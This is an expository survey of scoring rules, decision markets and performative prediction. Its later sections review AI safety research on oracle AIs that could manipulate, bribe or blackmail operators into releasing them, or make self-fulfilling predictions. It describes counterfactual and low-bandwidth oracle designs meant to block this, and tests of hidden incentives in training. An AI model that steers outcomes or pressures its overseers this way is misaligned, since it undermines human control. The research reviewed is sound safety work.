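This works for any company that wants the highest expected profit, but not for every preference. For a given report, the expert's expected payment is a straight-line function of the true probabilities. She chooses the best report for each set of probabilities, so her highest expected payment is the maximum of many straight-line functions, which forms a convex curve. She will recommend whichever action is highest on that curve. The company can therefore rely on her only if some convex function ranks the actions as the company does. Chen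 and colleagues proved that this condition is also sufficient, apart from a technical requirement at the edges.

A football league that wants close matches does not meet the condition. It prefers a match the home side has a 0.5 chance of winning to one where that chance is 0.2 or 0.8, but no convex function is higher at 0.5 than at both 0.2 and 0.8. The league therefore cannot get an expert to pick the closest match by paying her according to who wins.

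Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020) that if the company always follows the expert's recommendation, it can give her a strict incentive to reveal only one other thing, the expected value of the recommended action. If it also rewards her for predicting the details, she will again favour whatever is easiest to predict, as with the drama and the quiz. Suppose the best project has ten equally likely results, while another is certain to fail. Under the quadratic score, an honest expert would expect to score 0.1 if she recommended the best project and 1 if she recommended the failure.

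They also showed that every payment that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Othman and Sandholm's rule from the previous section is an example. Suppose a share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and its price starts at zero and rises steadily by 0.5 for each share the expert buys. If she believes the project has a 0.4 chance of success, she will buy until the price reaches 0.4, which gives her 0.8 shares for a total of 0.16. She gains 0.64 if the project succeeds and loses 0.16 if it fails, the same as under Othman and Sandholm's rule. The size of her purchase reveals her forecast, and as a shareholder she wants the company to take the best action.

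Much the same holds for several experts, if each might turn out to know anything at all about the actions. The company then can't let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend an action likely to fail. It also can't pay them according to how far they change its mind, as a prediction market does, so an expert with nothing new to add may earn as much as one whose information overturns the decision. Unlike with a market that uses random choice, the company can always follow the decision it reaches, but it learns nothing reliable about the actions it rejects and may pay for information it didn't need.

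### Outcomes that do not depend on the decision

The company needs a random draw because its choice determines which forecasts it can check. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats the draw as one of several interchangeable ways to score advice against something the advice cannot influence. In some cases, something the advice cannot influence is already available.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor planning a ceremony. She will hold it in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise. Her choice doesn't affect the weather, so she can always check the forecast against what happens. But the local weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall, so unlike the experts considered so far, he prefers one of the options.

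Suppose the mayor moves indoors if the forecast is above 0.4, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3. The quadratic score gives him 0.58 on average if he is honest. If he reports just over 0.4, he expects only 0.56 from the score, but if an indoor booking is worth 0.3 to him, his expected total rises to 0.86. The mayor can remove the temptation by paying him an extra 0.3 whenever she uses the park. He is then indifferent between the venues and cares only about his accuracy. Boutilier calls this a *compensation rule* and proves that the payment and the expert's private benefit must always add up to a proper score.

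The mayor may not know exactly what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If her estimate is wrong by 0.02, he can gain at most 0.02 by changing the venue. He loses twice the square of the amount by which he misstates his forecast, so he will not misstate it by more than 0.1. The mayor will therefore choose the wrong venue only if the true chance of rain is within 0.1 of her threshold, where the choice matters least to her. Boutilier derived general limits of this kind.

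Later work has dropped the assumption that the principal has a good estimate. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) designs contracts that get the expert to reveal both his forecast and his private stake. The principal has to pay him extra for this, and she may do better by accepting somewhat worse decisions in order to pay less. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses a similar conflict in an agent that states its confidence before each task and needs approval to go ahead. The agent is scored on every forecast, but it also values the approval.

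*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes a way to reward honest forecasts without choosing at random. A company choosing between two products might have private evidence about them, such as the results of a small customer test. It asks experts to forecast those results instead of sales. Because it already has the results, it can pay the experts for accuracy whichever product it launches, so it can always launch the one that looks better.

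In their simulations, the evidence is favourable two thirds of the time for a product that would succeed and one third of the time for one that would fail. If a product's chance of success is q, the chance of a favourable result is (1 + q)/3, so the company can calculate q from the forecast. But chances of success of 0.40 and 0.33 become forecasts of 0.467 and 0.444. The gap is a third as large, so under the quadratic score the penalty for failing to distinguish the two chances is a ninth as large. The company therefore has to pay more for the same care when the test is weaker.

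The method also requires that the experts have not seen the test results, that their information is independent of the test once we know whether the product would succeed, and that the company reports the results truthfully. A company with no evidence of its own can give one adviser a share of the profit and ask the others to forecast what she knows, provided she does not collude with them. In the simulations, learning programs paid this way came close to the best decisions possible with everyone's information combined. However, the programs were designed to receive independent signals, and experts who read the same trade press would not have that independence.

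## Models that change their own data: performative prediction

Decision markets pay people to reveal what they believe, whereas developers of a machine-learning model choose its settings to minimise its errors on past data. When an organisation uses the model, the predictions can change the outcomes being predicted. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next batch of data then differs from the batch it used to train the model, partly because of the model itself. Developers usually respond by retraining on newer data, which many regard as an endless chore.

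Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked in *Performative Prediction* when retraining does come to an end, and whether the final model is a good one. Their paper founded the field. (The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who were two of the four authors, has the same main title.)

### From a response function to a distribution map

In the concert example, the response function gives a single number, the chance of a full house. A bank's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant. A high interest rate may push some applicants into default, while others may change their payment habits to look safer. Perdomo and colleagues therefore replace the response function with a *distribution map* D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. For the critic, θ is her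 forecast p, and D(p) is the distribution in which the house is full with probability f(p).

Their results depend on how much the data change when the model's parameters change. They measure the difference between two distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A distribution map has *sensitivity* ε if the distance between the data distributions is never more than ε times the change in the parameters. When the critic raises her forecast by 0.1, the chance of a full house rises by 0.025, so her ε is 0.25.

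A *loss* measures a model's error, and lower is better. Suppose the critic uses the squared error (y − p)², where y is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if it doesn't. This is the quadratic score turned upside down, since that score equals 1 minus twice the squared error. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. There are two ways to define a good model in this setting:

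- A model is *performatively stable* if no other available model would have a lower expected loss on the data it produces.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other available model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Stability and optimality differ in the data used to evaluate the alternative models. A developer can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. To check optimality, the developer would have to know what would happen if each alternative were deployed.

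### Where retraining leads

Suppose the critic starts by publishing 0.80 for many similar concerts, and 72.5 per cent of them sell out. The forecast with the smallest squared error on these data is the average outcome, 0.725, so she switches to that. Now 70.6 per cent sell out, and she switches again, to 0.706.

| Published forecast | Chance of a full house | Expected squared error | Error of the best forecast on the same data |
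|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.2050 | 0.1994 |
| 0.725 | 0.706 | 0.2078 | 0.2075 |
| 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 |
| 0.700 (limit) | 0.700 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |

Each round brings her forecast four times closer to 0.70, the fixed point and the only stable forecast. The third column shows that her actual error rises with every retraining, even though each one looks like an improvement on the data she has.

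The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges. The loss must be *strongly convex* in the parameters, meaning that its slope rises by at least some amount γ for each unit that a parameter moves. It must also be *smooth*, meaning that moving a data point by one unit changes this slope by at most some amount β. If the sensitivity ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

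This follows from comparing two models a distance d apart, each retrained on the data it produces. The two sets of data differ by at most εd. At the best model for the first set, the average slope of the loss on that set is zero, and smoothness keeps the slope on the second set within βεd of zero. Strong convexity makes the slope on the second set grow by at least γ per unit of distance from that set's minimum, so the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings the models closer together. With repeated retraining, all starting points converge to a single model, which retraining leaves unchanged.

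For the critic, the slope of the loss is 2(p − y). It changes by 2 when either p or y changes by 1, so β and γ are both 2, and the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Her distance from 0.70 is multiplied by 0.25 each round, as the theorem allows. Keeping ε below 1 is also the condition under which a straight-line response function cannot have two fixed points. Unlike the fixed-point argument of the 1950s, the theorem also gives a way to find the stable forecast without knowing f.

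Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. If the critic's audience reacted against her, with f(p) = 1 − p, the sensitivity would be 1. Retraining would move a forecast of 0.80 to 0.20 and then back to 0.80, so she would never reach the correct forecast of 0.50. In the Covid example, where the government acts on any forecast above one half, retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no forecast is stable.

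Without strong convexity, which in ordinary machine learning only speeds up training, retraining may never settle. Suppose the loss is a straight line in the parameter θ, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The loss is then lowest at one end, and which end depends only on whether the line slopes up or down, however slightly. In the paper's example, a model at either end produces data that make the loss lowest at the other, so retraining jumps back and forth forever, however small the sensitivity is.

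### A simulated bank

To test the theorem, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly retrains a credit-scoring model. They used a public data set of borrowers, balanced so that half had defaulted, with features such as monthly income and the number of open credit lines. The bank predicted default with a logistic regression model. After each deployment, applicants shifted the features they could control, such as credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Each of these features shifted by ε times the weight the model gave it. The shifts gamed the model without changing applicants' chances of repaying.

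The researchers tried values of ε from 0.01 to 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was too large. Taking one small training step per deployment, instead of retraining fully, gave the same pattern but needed far more rounds. In a run with ε at 80, accuracy remained around 70 per cent as the model and the applicants adjusted to each other.

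The experiment confirms that the theorem describes what the algorithm does, given the assumed response. It is not evidence about real borrowers, because the researchers wrote the distribution map themselves. They also used the whole data set as the population, which removed the sampling noise a real bank would face. A further theorem, however, covers retraining on finite samples.

### Learning and steering

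Retraining leads the critic to 0.70, but she can do better. Her performative risk is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.525 − 0.8p + 0.5p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.80. There her expected loss is 0.205, against 0.210 at the stable forecast. Yet the concert sells out only 72.5 per cent of the time, so the optimal forecast is an exaggeration (which later researchers, looking at the same optimum, called dishonest).

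She gains because her exaggeration makes the outcome easier to predict. With a 0.70 chance of a full house, even a perfect forecast has an expected squared error of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210. With a 0.725 chance, that error falls to 0.199. Overstating the chance by 0.075 adds less than 0.006, which brings her total to 0.205.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts to make this visible. Suppose a model φ is currently in use and someone considers replacing it with θ. The performative risk of θ is

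The loss of a model θ on its own data equals its loss on the data from another model φ, plus the change in its loss when the data come from θ instead of φ.

An organisation can reduce the first part by *learning*, or describing the current data better. It can reduce the second part by *steering*, or changing the data to suit its model. If the critic moves from 0.70 to 0.80, her loss on the current data rises from 0.210 to 0.220, but the audience's response then lowers it by 0.015, to 0.205. Her measured accuracy improves through steering alone, since she has learned nothing.

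The critic's example is a special case of one in Perdomo and colleagues, a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast. In their example, the stable forecast lies μ/(1 − ε) away from one half and the optimal forecast μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ describes the coin's own bias. The concert has μ = 0.15 and ε = 0.25, so the stable forecast is 0.70 and the optimal one 0.80. For a less popular band with the opposite bias, they would be 0.30 and 0.20. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, the optimal forecast is therefore more extreme than the stable one in either direction. If the concert's audience reacted against the forecast with equal strength, so that ε was −0.25, the stable forecast would be 0.62 and the optimal one 0.60, because the critic would understate the chance in order to raise it.

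Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A retrained model is therefore nearly optimal when the data respond only weakly to it. In the concert example, the bound is 0.25 and the true distance is 0.10.

With a strong response, the forecast that retraining reaches may be the worst available. Suppose the response function is f(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p. The sensitivity is 0.75, so retraining still converges, to a forecast of 0.50 with an expected loss of 0.25. Announcing 0 or 1 would halve the loss to 0.125. The performative risk is concave and peaks at 0.50, so every other forecast does better.

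### What old data can reveal

To find her optimal forecast, the critic needs to know how her audience would react to forecasts she has not published. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's first half-decade, classifies problems by how much is known about the distribution map. An organisation that can simulate the response accurately can search for the optimal model on a computer. If an organisation sees only the data from the models it deploys, it can usually reach a stable model by retraining, provided the response is smooth enough, but finding the optimal one may require experiments on real people.

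Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that uses data from one deployment to rule out others without trying them. Suppose the critic has published 0.70 and knows only that her sensitivity is at most 0.25. A forecast that differs from hers by d would have a loss of 0.21 + d² on the current data, and the audience's reaction could lower this by at most 0.25d. If d is above 0.25, the new forecast cannot beat the old one, so she can rule out any forecast below 0.45 or above 0.95.

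An easier approach is to estimate the response from past records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) examined when this is possible for predictions that affect only the outcome, as when a forecast of default changes a borrower's interest rate and so the chance of default. They suggest recording each prediction and using it as another input when training a new model of the outcome.

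Suppose a bank gives each applicant a debt score x between 0 and 1, and the true default risk is 0.3x plus 0.2 times the bank's prediction. If the bank always predicted x, its records would show a default rate of 0.5x. The records would look the same if the risk were simply 0.5x and predictions had no effect. But if the bank then halved every prediction, an applicant with a score of 0.8 would have a default risk of 0.32, while the second explanation implies 0.40. No amount of data from the old model can distinguish the two explanations, because applicants with the same score always received the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang proved that data from any deterministic model has this limitation unless something else is known about the problem.

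They found three circumstances that help. The simplest is randomness in the predictions, such as the noise some organisations add to protect privacy. Applicants with the same debt then receive different predictions, and the bank can compare their outcomes. The comparison only shows the effect of predictions within the range the noise covers. Adding noise may also mean charging people interest rates partly at random, which the researchers say they cannot currently observe because of the rules on lenders.

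A deterministic model can also be informative if it is more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. If the bank had predicted x² instead of x, its records would follow the curve 0.3x + 0.2x². Someone who knew that debt itself has a straight-line effect could attribute the bend to the predictions. Finally, many models only sort people into classes such as high and low risk. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are almost alike, so a jump in defaults at the cutoff measures the effect of the label. To apply the result to people far from the cutoff, the bank must assume that the label affects everyone equally.

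The last two routes depend on assumptions that the records may not be able to test. In simulations based on US census data, models that included past predictions as an input still worked after the predictor changed, as long as one of the three conditions held. When none held, including past predictions made the results worse. The researchers advise changing a deployed model in small steps, because conclusions become less reliable as its predictions move further from those in the records.

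### Who has the power to steer

An unknown critic who published the same forecasts would influence nobody. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) turned this observation into a measure of a firm's influence. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change in its users' data that it could cause by changing its algorithm. If the critic currently publishes 0.70, she would have the largest effect by announcing 0 instead, which lowers the chance of a full house from 0.70 to 0.525, so her performative power is 0.175.

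Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm that only trains on existing data could gain at most 4L times its performative power by steering as well as possible. A firm with no performative power therefore has nothing to gain from steering. For firms with some power, the bound can be very loose. In the critic's case the bound is 0.7, while her actual gain is 0.005.

Competition reduces the incentive to steer the outcome. Suppose several critics share the concert's audience equally, with each reader following one critic, and each critic chooses the forecast that minimises her own squared error. The audience's overall response depends on the average forecast, so each of ten critics has a tenth of the influence that a single critic would have. The table gives the forecasts that no critic would want to change, given the others' forecasts.

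| Number of critics | Forecast each one publishes | Chance of a full house | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.2050 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.710 | 0.2068 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.2087 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.702 | 0.2093 |
| No limit | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.2100 |

The paper shows more generally that as the number of equal firms grows, their models approach a stable one, because each firm takes the data as given. If the firms collude, they have the power of a monopoly and choose the optimal model. In this setting, competition makes forecasts more truthful but less accurate by the firms' own measure.

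In a different market, competition between just two firms removes all their power. Hardt and colleagues consider firms that accept or reject applicants, who can spend effort or money to improve their features and always go to the firm that offers them the better deal. If one firm sets a higher bar than it needs to, its rival sets a lower one and takes its applicants. Both end up with the lowest bar they can set without losing money, and neither can make applicants improve more by raising its own. This resembles the standard economic model in which two sellers of identical goods compete the price down to cost. The result depends on people being able to switch freely; the two critics in the table, whose readers stay loyal, still exaggerate by 0.03.

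### Moving a search result down one place

Researchers can measure such power directly in search engines. A search engine's ranking is in effect a prediction of what people want, and people tend to click on what they see first. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results and demoting its rivals' services. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

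Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the order of search results affects clicks. They built a browser extension that randomly left each results page unchanged or altered it before the user saw it. Some alterations swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

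The top result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24 per cent, a loss of about 44 per cent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and showing advertisements and boxes above it together reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would have found little wrong with any of the orders tested, and the researchers describe them all as close to performatively stable. Google's own order was still better in one respect, because its first choice attracted more clicks in the top position than the other results did when they took its place. Relevance and position both affected clicks, and click data from a single ranking would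 not have separated their effects.

The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the volunteers may not be typical users. The Commission's decision had reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places, which makes the figures more credible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use them in a rough calculation for a shopping site that gets 80 per cent of its search visitors through Google. With some further assumptions about the site's usual rank, they estimate that Google could redirect about 30 per cent of the site's traffic.

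We can measure a model's influence without knowing whether that influence is harmful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), another survey, proposes that organisations rate a model on two scales: how strongly it can change its environment and how severe the changes would be. It concludes that the field now needs practical rules for governing such models as well as better algorithms.

### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

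The retraining theorem does not cover the many cases in which people change what they do when a prediction crosses a threshold. The data jump at that point, so their sensitivity to the prediction has no finite bound. Perdomo (2025), whose randomised forecaster dealt with the Covid example, showed that such a forecaster can also find suitable forecasts efficiently, however people respond.

His method borrows from research on forecasting against an adversary. In that setting, a forecaster announces a probability each day, and an opponent who has seen it decides what happens. Some algorithms keep the forecaster's average error close to zero even then. They track past errors and choose each new forecast where earlier errors on similar forecasts cancel out. The same algorithms work when the public reacts to forecasts, because the public is no harder to deal with than an opponent who can choose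 any outcome. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n rules she used and picks one at random for each new case.

The resulting forecasts are correct on average, both overall and within each group on a list chosen beforehand, such as the students of one school. After n rounds, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as it would if forecasts had no influence. For a single overall average, the theorem guarantees with 95 per cent confidence an error below 0.08 after 10,000 rounds and below 0.008 after a million. That suits a school system that makes predictions about thousands of students a year, but offers little to someone forecasting a national election, who may see only a dozen comparable events in her life. The guarantee also requires the response to forecasts to stay the same throughout.

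Perdomo also proved that these forecasts are performatively stable under squared error, and that they can have the highest loss of any forecast. In his example, the public follows the forecast so closely that the event's true probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. As in the Covid example, only a forecaster who randomises can be right on average. If she switches between 0.50 and a figure just above it, her expected loss is about 0.25, the highest possible here. Announcing 0 would reduce it to 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1 per cent of the time.

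He concludes that accurate forecasts of social events are always possible but often undesirable. How often depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast. In the concert example, where the audience is only mildly suggestible, insisting on a correct forecast adds 0.005 to the loss. The low loss at 0 is also a doubtful reason to announce 0, because announcing 1 would give exactly the same loss but, as in the bank-run example, very different consequences. Perdomo notes that the loss can be chosen to account for this, for example by rewarding a model for bringing about a good outcome instead of for predicting one. Someone then has to decide which outcomes are good, a question that aiming for accuracy had seemed to avoid.

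## Safety researchers on oracles that manipulate through their answers

The critic who announces 0.80 instead of 0.70 improves her score by 0.005 and sells a few extra tickets. AI safety researchers asked how the same incentive would affect a system that could predict the effects of its answers far better than any critic, and whose answers guided much larger decisions.

The question came from a proposal to make AI safer by confining a system and using it only as an oracle that answers questions. A system that can act freely, for instance by running software or spending money, could do great harm if its goals differ from its operators'. With an oracle, the operators can benefit from the system's knowledge and still make every decision themselves.

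An oracle can still affect the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that a sufficiently skilled oracle might persuade, bribe or blackmail its operators into giving it more control, however securely it is confined. An oracle that aims only at accuracy could also cause trouble by choosing an answer that makes itself true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle can do this more easily if it chooses its own wording. It also notes that people who ask about future risks need answers that make themselves false, because they hope to prevent whatever the oracle warns them about. A reward for accuracy therefore penalises the most useful warnings.

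### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would always give such an answer. The operators could remove that incentive by switching it off before anyone reads its answer, but then it would have no reason to write anything useful.

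Their *counterfactual oracle* avoids this with a random draw. With some small probability, the operators hide the answer from everyone, including themselves, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. Otherwise the oracle receives no reward, and the operators switch it off before reading the answer.

The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer cannot influence the outcome. It does best by reporting what it expects to happen if its answer goes unread. It would gain nothing by writing an answer that persuades the operators to release it, because it has already received a reward of zero by the time they read the answer.

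Suppose such an oracle replaces the critic, with the squared error as its penalty, and that a concert with no published forecast has a 0.65 chance of selling out. The operators hide one forecast in twenty. On those concerts, a forecast of 0.65 has an expected error of 0.2275, while the critic's exaggerated 0.80 would have an error of 0.25, so exaggerating no longer reduces the penalty. But when the operators publish the 0.65, the chance of selling out becomes 0.525 + 0.25 × 0.65, or about 0.69. The forecast is correct if it stays hidden, but slightly too low if it is published.

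Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which earned between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the forecast. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5, the fixed point, would have been correct. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. By the paper's formula, even a forecaster that perfectly predicted what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast would have a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts.

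This kind of error is harmless in a warning. In the Covid example, where no public forecast is correct, a counterfactual oracle would answer that the surge is certain, because it predicts what happens if the government hears nothing. The government would then act and prevent the surge, so the forecast would turn out false but still give the government the information it needed.

The design has other drawbacks. The operators must be able to check the hidden answers. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work yields useful advice only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Training is also slow. If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, they need 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training examples.

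Users must also avoid asking a second oracle when the first one's answer disappears. If the first oracle predicts that they will ask, it will forecast what happens after they read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think that people who badly want an answer would probably ask again, perhaps in different words. They also describe two companies that each own a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast is based on the assumption that nobody will see it but that the public will see the other oracle's forecast.

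Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula illustrates the effect for the company that would earn 6 with no forecast. If one oracle forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8, to which the first should respond with 8.88, and so on. They agree only at 10.5, the same forecast that a single oracle would reach if it always published. Rubi and Johannes conclude that only fixed points are stable in such a situation, which is true for this company but not always. If the public reacts against forecasts, so that f(p) = 1 − p, one oracle can forecast 0.2 and the other 0.8, and each is correct given the other. In both cases, hiding one oracle's answer no longer removes the influence of forecasts.

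*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* presents a version of the design in which answers are hidden only in the world model that the oracle uses to choose them. Operators can therefore read every answer, but the result presumably depends heavily on how well the model describes a world in which nobody reads them.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, always shows its answer but must choose it from a list of answers that the operators consider safe. In the extreme case it can only say yes or no, and is unlikely to talk anyone into releasing it with a single word. For longer answers, the operators would have to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only answers shorter than that.

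Suppose the operators consider messages of up to five bits safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if they can check each half before asking for the next. If they can check only the complete answer, both oracles' rewards depend on the combined effect of the two halves, which together might form a dangerous message. A single oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions poses the same problem, so the operators must reward each answer separately.

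A short list limits how much the oracle can say, but announcing an answer on the list may still make it true. Suppose the oracle must name which of three shares will rise most next week. Without an announcement, they would rise by 3, 2 and 1 per cent. If naming a share adds half a percentage point to its rise, only the first is a correct answer. If it adds four points, the oracle will be right whichever share it names, and its reward gives it no reason to prefer the one that would have done best anyway. With the worst questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke write, the oracle "is not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". They therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle announces it.

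The operators also give up detail, though they can ask for judgements that are hard to put into a formula. If they want to know which research project to fund, they can fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The drawback, as with the random choices in a decision market, is that they have to fund a project nobody recommended.

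### Would training produce a manipulator?

Both designs protect against an oracle that looks for the most rewarding answer by any means, but a system trained to predict might not do that. Abram Demski explored this question in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story about a company's employees arguing over their general-purpose prediction machine. Demski did not fully endorse any of his characters, but the story's argument that the machine would manipulate people rests on a few assumptions that we can examine separately.

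One claim is that the machine's predictions affect what happens, and that several different predictions would each come true if announced. An intern raises this concern early in the story, saying that the machine would have to choose between them somehow. The claim is hard to deny for an influential forecaster, as the bank run example showed.

Another assumption is that the training rewards influence, which the story's mathematician doubts. She contrasts the machine with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries different outputs and training strengthens whichever received the highest reward. The machine only adjusts its predictions towards what it observed.

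The concert shows how much depends on this. Suppose that after every concert, training moves the forecast a little towards 1 if the hall was full and a little towards 0 if it wasn't. Like full retraining, this leads to the stable forecast of 0.70. Mathematically, the slope of the performative risk at a forecast p is

2(p − f(p)) + 0.25(1 − 2p).

The first term is the effect of learning, and the second is the effect of steering. Ordinary training follows only the first term, which is zero at 0.70, so it doesn't push the forecast any higher, even though the whole slope there is −0.1 and a higher forecast would reduce the error. Reinforcement learning compares the scores that different forecasts received, so it would raise the forecast and settle at 0.80.

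This is the main sceptical argument, and it is correct for a single prediction. It also applies to a system that might answer one question less accurately to make a later one easier. Training would penalise the parts of the system responsible for the lost accuracy, while every part that answers the later question would benefit equally. Training would therefore tend to weaken the parts that caused the loss and keep those that only benefited from the easier question.

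But a system can make harmful self-fulfilling predictions without any reward for influence. With the bank-run response function, whose fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the same kind of training moves any forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and any forecast above 0.6 to 0.9. A newspaper that starts at 0.65 will end up announcing a 90 per cent chance of a run, and the bank will probably fail, even though no part of the training favoured that outcome.

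A system that names one outcome instead of giving probabilities, as a language model usually does, can drift even further. Suppose a model predicts whether blue or green will be next season's fashionable colour. Blue always wins when the model predicts it, while green wins 99 per cent of the time when predicted. Each season, the developers retrain the model to name each colour as often as it has just been winning. Each retraining then multiplies green's share by 0.99. If the colours start even, green will win less than one time in a hundred after 400 rounds, only because predictions of blue were slightly more self-fulfilling.

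*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes how a learning program could find a fixed point without recognising itself as part of the world it predicts, although the argument for manipulation seems to assume that it must. The program may have information about a famous prediction machine but treat that machine like any other object. It drafts a forecast of the world that includes the machine's next announcement. If the announcement would change the outcome, the program revises the announcement to match the new outcome, because the machine has always been right before. It repeats this until the draft is consistent. In the concert example, it would reach 0.70 by the same steps as retraining, but without publishing anything along the way.

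If developers train a model only on old records, its predictions never affect the training data, so training doesn't reward it for influencing that data. Rubi and Johannes point out that training doesn't discourage such influence either, because a model that takes its own influence into account and one that ignores it would make the same predictions on the old records. They call a model *consequence-blind* if it ignores every effect of its predictions, and they regard this as the ideal for safety. However, they think it unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that would make it more likely. They are more hopeful that models will be *myopic*, meaning that they choose each prediction only for its own accuracy and not to make later ones easier.

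The story's economist worries for a different reason. She compares the machine first to a decision market and then to a prediction market, in which many small models compete for influence by predicting well. A trader in a market can profit by causing an event that nobody else expects. If a bet on a factory fire is priced at 0.05, an arsonist can buy shares cheaply before setting the fire. Competition inside the machine might therefore favour surprising events, whereas a machine that maximised its overall accuracy would favour predictable ones. The two fears contradict each other, which suggests that the danger depends on details of the training that the word "accuracy" doesn't specify.

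### Testing for hidden incentives

Some of those details can be tested in small experiments. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's data caused by the system itself. They call an incentive *hidden* if exploiting it would improve performance but the learning algorithm wouldn't learn to do so. They built simple tests in which a system could score better by changing its data, to see which algorithms would exploit this.

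In one test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step, which makes it perfectly predictable. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now but improves the score later. According to the sceptical argument, training should not reward this kind of trade-off.

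Under ordinary training, the program almost never took the opportunity, as the sceptics would expect. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common way to tune learning programs. It runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the programs often learned to make the false prediction, although the measure of error was the same. Copies that had made their own later predictions easier scored well at the next replacement.

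Another test used a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. The table gives the rewards.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

The researchers set the program to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Ordinary training produced this behavior, but population-based training often produced cooperation, even when it selected survivors after every step. A program that starts to defect among cooperators gains 0.5 once, but then gets −0.5 at each step while the cooperators get 0, so it is likely to be replaced.

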